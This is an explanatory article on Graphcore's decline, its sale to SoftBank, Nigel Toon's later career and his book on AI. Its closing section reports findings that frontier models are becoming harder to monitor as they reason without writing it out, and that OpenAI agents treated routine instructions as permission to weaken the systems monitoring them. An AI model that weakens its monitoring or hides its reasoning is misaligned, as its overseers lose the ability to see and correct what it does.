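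Investors had already begun to write down their shares. In 2022 Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment manager, cut the value of one fund's holding from $16.6m to $11.9m, and Sequoia also marked its stake down, later reportedly to nothing. In XPU.pub's view, Sequoia's decision put off other investors. This is plausible because Sequoia had a seat on the board and knew the company's prospects better than any new investor could.

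### Why the IPU sold so poorly

Toon blames a shortage of capital. When he sold the company, he told reporters that the "missing ingredient" had been "scale and level of investment" (Sifted, *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation*, 2024). He also said that Graphcore's 500 people had been competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on AI chips. He is right that Graphcore could not match Nvidia's spending on new chips and software. Bow, its last chip before the sale, was only an improved GC200, and a richer company would probably have released a completely new design by 2022.

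Graphcore had more than $440m at the end of 2020, when it was already shipping the GC200 in volume, but its revenue the next year was only $5m. It had enough money to test demand for the chip, and few customers wanted it. It ran short of capital later, largely because investors could see how low its sales were.

Software is a better explanation. It accounts for customers who liked the chip's speed but stayed with Nvidia. Even a customer that had chosen the IPU could turn to Nvidia, as the Dutch cloud company HyperAI did. Its chief executive, Andrew Foe, thought in 2021 that Graphcore could be superior to Nvidia. According to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*, HyperAI then could not get the technical support it needed, became an Nvidia partner and sued Graphcore for breach of contract in March 2024. More money would have paid for more support engineers,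 so Toon's explanation partly applies here too. But Nvidia's customers could also get help from thousands of other CUDA users, and Graphcore couldn't have replaced that help by hiring engineers.

The timing of the product was just as damaging. Former employees told Sifted that the company had made poor commercial and technical decisions, and that the AI market had moved in the wrong direction for it. Large language models became the main reason to buy AI chips, but they did not fit in the IPU's on-chip memory. Graphcore blamed the economy for "softer demand for hardware sales" in 2022. Weak demand does not explain 2023, when Graphcore took in about $4m while buyers waited months for Nvidia's GPUs.

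Graphcore also attributed the fall in its 2022 revenue to "lower hardware sales to key strategic customers", according to Techzine. It had so few large customers that losing one was bound to hurt, and losing Microsoft also removed the most visible place for developers to try an IPU. Yet Microsoft had tested the chip for years before the deal ended, and presumably would have bought more if the IPU had run its language models better than GPUs did. The weak software and the poor fit with large models probably hurt Graphcore most. Graphcore then lacked the capital to try again with a new chip.

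### The sale to SoftBank

Graphcore was looking for a buyer within about two months of its going-concern warning. On 5 December 2023 Chrysalis Investments, a London-listed investment trust, told its shareholders about a "likely disposal" without naming the company. Its *Disposal and Liquidity Update* (2024) confirmed that this was Graphcore. The Telegraph reported talks with SoftBank in February 2024, and Data Center Dynamics' *AI chip maker Graphcore in talks over 400m sale* gave a price of about £400m.

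The sale needed approval under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the British government block or set conditions on purchases of companies in sensitive fields. According to UKTN (2024), the Telegraph's sources worried that this would delay the deal. Toon said that the government had approved it after a national security review, and that the competition regulator had also approved it. SoftBank took control on 11 July 2024, and the investors' representatives, including Miller, left the board the same day, according to the official register (Companies House, *Graphcore Limited*). Graphcore announced the sale the next morning. By then the May deadline in its accounts had passed, so it must have made its cash last longer than planned or found more.

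Neither Graphcore nor SoftBank disclosed the price. The figure most often quoted is $500m, or £390m, which the BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm* attributes to other reports. Toon called $500m inaccurate but did not give the correct figure. Sifted's sources said only that SoftBank had paid less than the nearly $700m investors had put in.

Two investors' results suggest that the price was above $500m. Molten Ventures (formerly Draper Esprit), an investor since the Series A, got back 0.9 times its money. Schroder British Opportunities, a trust that invested in late 2020, recovered its original capital minus some expenses, according to the magazine Shares. If the other investors did about as well, SoftBank paid more than $600m. But this estimate is rough, because shares from different rounds can carry different rights and some investors may have recovered much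 less.

### Who received money

Graphcore's investors held preference shares. When a company is sold, owners of such shares typically get back what they invested before ordinary shareholders receive anything. For example, if investors had put in $700m on these terms and a buyer paid $600m, the investors would take all of it and the ordinary shareholders would get nothing. At a price of $2.77bn, the ordinary shareholders would have received a great deal.

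Graphcore's employees had ordinary shares, as options or stock that they would receive over time. Toon confirmed that employees would get nothing for these shares. Some had worked there for years, and the valuations announced with each funding round had made their shares look valuable. A post-money valuation treats every share as worth what the newest investors paid, although those investors are also buying protection that employees do not have.

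Toon said he would receive a payout himself. Founders usually hold ordinary shares, so the payout probably came from preference shares he had bought or from a separate payment agreed as part of the sale.

Investors did far better than employees but lost most of the gains they had recorded. Molten had valued its stake at £113.5m in 2022 but received $26m, or about £20m. Molten Ventures' *Exit and Investment Update* (2024) credits the firm's preference shares with recovering most of what it had invested. Chrysalis expected about $56m, a quarter more than its latest valuation of its stake, and said its place in the capital structure (the order in which investors are paid) had led to a "significantly better outcome". Icera's investors, by comparison, had made a profit.

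### Why Toon gave up independence

Toon had originally planned to list Graphcore on a stock market, and in 2019 he and Knowles told Murgia they wanted to do so within five years. They had also wanted to list Icera, but the financial crisis forced them to sell it. Toon said they had "loaded up on cash" this time because they expected another downturn. After the Series E, he said in an interview, which Graphcore republished, that he had no intention of letting the company fall into foreign ownership, as the British chip designer Arm had when SoftBank bought it in 2016. Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Arm and an early investor in Graphcore, had opposed that sale and told Murgia it was "a great shame".

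When SoftBank bought Graphcore, Toon said that capital had become "more challenging" to raise over the previous two years and that SoftBank could provide it. He also expected SoftBank to help Graphcore reach big customers. He called the purchase "a tremendous endorsement of our team", according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*, and said Graphcore would hire more people in Britain. He has since argued that British pension funds should invest more in young companies.

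These were good reasons to accept SoftBank's offer, but by then Toon had few alternatives. Graphcore, with $4m in annual revenue and a going-concern warning, could not realistically have listed on a stock market, and its existing investors had not offered enough money to keep it independent. His best chance of a listing was probably in 2021, when Graphcore still had most of its Series E money and stock market investors were willing to buy shares in technology companies with little revenue.

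## After the sale: Toon's role, his investment firm and his views on AI

Toon stayed on as chief executive after SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. Knowles left first, ceasing to be a director in August 2025, and Graphcore told Sifted that he was stepping away "to enjoy his many other interests in life". Toon had hinted in a Times interview earlier that year that he might step back too, but Graphcore said he would continue to lead the company.

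Toon became executive chair at some point in early 2026. Graphcore's biography of him still gave his title as chief executive in February. By 18 April, a company listing from Beaconstone VC gave his title as executive chairman and Marcus McElroy's as general manager. It included no chief executive, so McElroy was probably already running the company day to day. When Toon resigned on 31 July, he wrote that he was leaving Graphcore "in safe hands" with McElroy in charge.

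### Graphcore under SoftBank

According to Toon's farewell statement, Graphcore had nearly 1,000 employees when he left, about twice as many as when he sold it. He wrote that it had opened large development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India, and had expanded in Taiwan, Poland, Cambridge and London. It was due to move into a purpose-built headquarters in Bristol that September. These claims all come from Toon, who had reason to present the company favourably.

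SoftBank's spending makes the growth in staff believable. On 10 April 2026 Graphcore issued a single new share for $457m, and a spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank, according to Digital Today, which cited CNBC. SoftBank owns the whole company and can pay any sum for one share, so the price is no guide to Graphcore's value. The payment equalled about two-thirds of everything Graphcore had raised as an independent company, and a person familiar with both companies expected more funding to follow that year.

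Much of the hiring may have been in India. Peddie reports in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* that SoftBank committed to a £1bn engineering campus in Bengaluru with 500 semiconductor jobs. If Graphcore had filled all those jobs by July 2026, they would account for nearly all its staff growth since the sale. Toon had promised in 2024 that Graphcore would hire more people in Britain, but he did not say in his farewell statement how many it had hired there.

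He gave no sales figure either, and in August 2025 the company's latest accounts were still for 2023. SoftBank funds the company, so a larger staff is not evidence of more customers.

Graphcore has also said little about its products. In August 2025 it told Sifted that it was developing "the next generation of AI compute", but did not describe a chip. The latest announcement on its website was then nine months old and was about 75 new jobs.

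Peddie writes that Graphcore is developing a chip called Izanagi with Ampere Computing, a server processor designer that SoftBank also owns. By his account, Izanagi combines the IPU's parallel processing with Ampere's processors, and SoftBank wanted it in its Stargate project's data centres in 2026. He argues that Graphcore would then have a guaranteed buyer, because SoftBank controls both sides of the transaction.

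A guaranteed buyer would solve the problem that hurt Graphcore most, but Peddie overstates SoftBank's control. SoftBank's partners in Stargate include OpenAI and Oracle, which have their own views on which chips to use. Peddie also cites no statement from SoftBank, Graphcore or Ampere about Izanagi, and he says Bow has 47.5 MB of on-chip memory, when it has about 900 MB. Toon's farewell statement doesn't mention Izanagi, and the only chip it names is the first Colossus, from 2018.

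Toon's statement gives one new detail about the period before the sale, that Graphcore entered "a close partnership" with SoftBank in 2023. If SoftBank paid for work under that partnership, the money would help explain how Graphcore got past May 2024, when, according to its accounts, it would need new funding. This is only a guess, because Toon gives no terms.

### BlankPage Capital

Toon was still running Graphcore when he set up his investment firm. In August 2025, Sifted's *Graphcore CEO to launch deeptech VC fund* reported from company filings that he was starting BlankPage Capital with Ekaterina Almasque, a former general partner at the Finnish venture firm OpenOcean. According to London Tech Week's *Ekaterina Almasque*, she had earlier been a managing director at Samsung's Catalyst Fund, and had invested in Graphcore and sat on its board.

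A venture firm raises most of its money from "limited partners", such as pension funds, insurers and wealthy families, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It usually keeps an annual fee and a share of any profit. On its website, BlankPage invited both limited partners and companies to get in touch, and said it would launch in 2025 and make growth-stage investments in Britain and the rest of Europe. These are the larger investments that companies need once they have a product to make and sell. In July 2026 Toon described the firm's focus more narrowly, as semiconductor and AI companies that are trying to grow.

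BlankPage does not appear to have announced a completed fund or an investment by early December 2026. Toon wrote in July that the "new journey has already started", which could refer to a first deal or just to meetings with possible limited partners.

Growth-stage investing is hard for a new firm to start in because the sums are so large. To put $50m into each of ten companies, BlankPage would need a $500m fund, which would be a lot to raise for two partners who have never run a fund together. With a smaller fund, it could still join rounds that bigger firms lead. Toon could then offer companies his experience of running chip companies through design, manufacture, fundraising and sale, which most investors don't have.

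For almost a year, Toon led Graphcore, an AI chip company, while preparing to invest in others, some of which might compete with it. He had been in a similar position at XMOS while Graphcore was growing inside it. His resignation from Graphcore removed most of the conflict of interest, although he says he will keep supporting the company "from the side-lines".

### Public and board posts

Toon's most important public post has been at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which directs more than £8bn a year of government money into research and innovation. UKRI listed him as a board member in August 2023, and Graphcore's biography of him in February 2026 described him as UKRI's senior non-executive director. It is unclear whether he still held the post in December 2026. If he did, he would have to declare his interest in BlankPage, because UKRI also gives grants to young technology companies.

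He has also been a member of the Prime Minister's Business Council, a group of executives who advise the government. This appears to be a past role, since his publisher wrote in February 2024 that he "has sat" on it.

In summer 2024, around the time of the sale to SoftBank, Toon became an independent director of Intrinsic Semiconductor Technologies, which University College London spun out in 2017. Clarke explains in *UK memory startup appoints Graphcore’s Toon to board* that Intrinsic's memory stores data by moving gaps left by missing oxygen atoms within silicon oxide, and keeps that data without power. Toon said the company had "started to make some big commercial breakthroughs". It is also unclear whether he is still on its board.

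### The argument about growth capital

Toon argues that Britain and the rest of Europe produce good technology companies but don't give them enough money to expand. He made this case most fully when he sold Graphcore. He said the company had raised capital successfully, but called the amount "tiny when compared to other major players in the space". According to BTW Media, he also said that "the majority of it came from other regions" and that Britain needed to fix this. Outlook Business' *SoftBank Acquires AI ChipMaker Graphcore for Undisclosed Amount* reported that in July 2024 he partly blamed British pension funds.

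These are two separate complaints, and Graphcore's history supports them to different degrees.

The complaint about where the money came from is fair. London firms led or jointly led three of Graphcore's six funding rounds, but German, American and Canadian investors led the others. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan led the last and largest round, at a time when Toon thought British savings should have been backing the Bristol company.

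Pension savers might have been disappointed by an investment in Graphcore. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested at the company's highest valuation and, like other late investors, probably got back roughly what it had put in, but only after three and a half years. A pension fund that invested in many such companies could accept a few results like this, but it would need some of the others to do extremely well.

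The complaint about the amount is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* set Toon's explanation against the roughly $700m that the company had raised, a sum few European chip companies had ever had. Graphcore also lacked customers well before it ran short of money. Nvidia did spend about $7.3bn on research and development in its financial year to January 2023, ten times what Graphcore raised as an independent company, but no likely change in British pension investment would have closed that gap. If Graphcore needed to match Nvidia's spending, it needed an owner like SoftBank.

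The market for British chip companies has since changed a great deal. Pattanaik (2026) reports in *UK AI chip start-up Fractile raises $720m at $7bn valuation* that Fractile, a chip company based in London and Bristol, raised $720m at a valuation of $7bn in November 2026. Before selling a chip, Fractile raised slightly more in this one round than Graphcore had in all of its announced rounds, at about two and a half times Graphcore's highest valuation. Harold (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI chip moment* that Fractile's first products are due in 2027, and that it places custom DRAM directly above the processor's logic, which is meant to provide both the speed and the capacity that the IPU could not offer together.

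The British government's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, took part in the round. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) justified the investment in terms close to Toon's, saying that other countries had too often collected the rewards of British inventions. But the four firms that led the round, Lightspeed, Founders Fund, Thrive Capital and Redpoint, are all American.

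Fractile's round therefore suggests that a British chip company can raise growth capital, but it also supports Toon's view that most of the private money still comes from abroad. British pension funds have begun to do more. By May 2026 some had invested in the British Growth Partnership Fund, which had £200m at its first close, enough to start investing (Professional Pensions, *Pension funds invest in British Growth Partnership Fund*). That is less than half the size of Fractile's round, and the fund will presumably spread it over many companies.

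The comparison with Fractile also suggests that timing and results matter more to investors than nationality. Fractile raised its money during a boom in AI spending and before customers could judge its chips. Graphcore also raised money easily until investors had seen several years of low sales. After 2027, investors will judge Fractile by its sales too.

Toon now has a financial interest in this argument. If British pension funds put more money into growth-stage technology companies, much of it will go through specialist venture firms such as BlankPage. He evidently believes the argument, though, since he was making it before the firm existed.

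### How AI Thinks

Toon published *How AI Thinks*, a book for general readers, on 8 February 2024, the same month that the press reported Graphcore's talks with SoftBank. The book, whose subtitle ends with "how we can control it", covers the history of computing and AI, how the technology works and what it might do for health, education and the climate.

The publisher's summary contrasts AI with older computers, which were very good at storing information and following rules but could not respond to a question as a person might. According to Toon, AI systems can do so because people "train AI to train itself". Programmers build a network and a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its answers improve, rather than writing the rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence. Toon is happy to describe the result as thinking, and the summary calls such systems "machine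 intelligences of our own creation".

In *Who Knows What You Are Thinking*, an interview with Byrne before a literary festival in October 2024, Toon said that humans still run AI and that it is a long way from reproducing the human brain or consciousness. The investor Avid Larizadeh-Duggan, who endorsed Toon's book, took from it that AI is a uniquely powerful but limited tool that stays under human control if people take the time to learn how it works. The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill also liked the book, but said it explains how AI "may (we hope) be controlled".

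Most of the risks Toon discussed with Byrne come from people and institutions using AI badly. He thought deepfakes, which make real people appear to say things they didn't, should obviously be illegal. He worried about false information spreading through messaging apps and about how much companies know about their users. He also described how China's government uses technology to keep crime low, and how it can use the same system against someone who has "said something that goes against the state".

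He attributed the Chinese approach largely to a Confucian tradition in which people rely on their leaders for safety, and contrasted it with Christian ideas of equality and independence. This overstates the role of culture, since Taiwan shares the Confucian tradition but is a democracy with a free press.

Toon wants websites to be clearer about cookies, and wants social media companies, search engines and shops to warn people more plainly about what they may do with personal data. He suggests a framework that governments could use to assess AI projects and protect the privacy of individuals and businesses. On whether messaging companies should check what people send, he asked, "do we want Elon Musk to be the person making that decision?" and offered elected representatives as the alternative.

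Elected representatives do have a better claim to set such rules than the owner of an app. But Toon also acknowledged that a company would have to look at everyone's messages to enforce them, and that difficulty remains whoever makes the rules. Many apps encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. If the company builds a way round the encryption, criminals and hostile governments may find it too.

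### Whether people can control AI by understanding it

The strongest evidence against Toon's optimism comes from the companies and government bodies that build and test the most advanced models. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that these models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

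This is a serious problem for the view that AI is a tool that stays under control as long as people learn how it works. OpenAI's researchers understand their models far better than readers of an introductory book ever will, and they still could not fully explain what their agents had done. Toon's point that AI is nowhere near human consciousness doesn't help much either, because a system that isn't conscious can still be hard to control if it pursues a task in ways its operators neither intend nor notice.

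Toon is still right that humans run AI, because people decide which models to train, what those models may have access to and when to shut them down. But they can only use that authority well if they know what a system is doing, and that has become harder to find out. His proposed rules don't address this. Clearer cookie notices and a ban on deepfakes would help against people who misuse AI, but would do nothing about a model that evades its developer's monitoring.

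Toon does not appear to have replied to this objection in public or changed his view since 2024, but Graphcore's language has changed. When SoftBank bought the company, it said the two would work towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. By August 2025, with Toon still in charge, Graphcore was describing itself as part of SoftBank's mission "to unlock artificial super intelligence". A company that intends to help build something more intelligent than people needs a better explanation of how people would control it than the one Toon gave in 2024.

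He also had a commercial reason to present AI as controllable. When he wrote the book he was selling AI chips, and strict limits on training large models would have reduced demand for them. The rules he suggested to Byrne would fall mainly on social media, messaging and shopping companies. He has since left Graphcore, but through BlankPage he still depends on the growth of AI. None of this makes him wrong, and the time he spent in an interview on surveillance and the loss of privacy suggests that he wasn't only trying to promote his industry.
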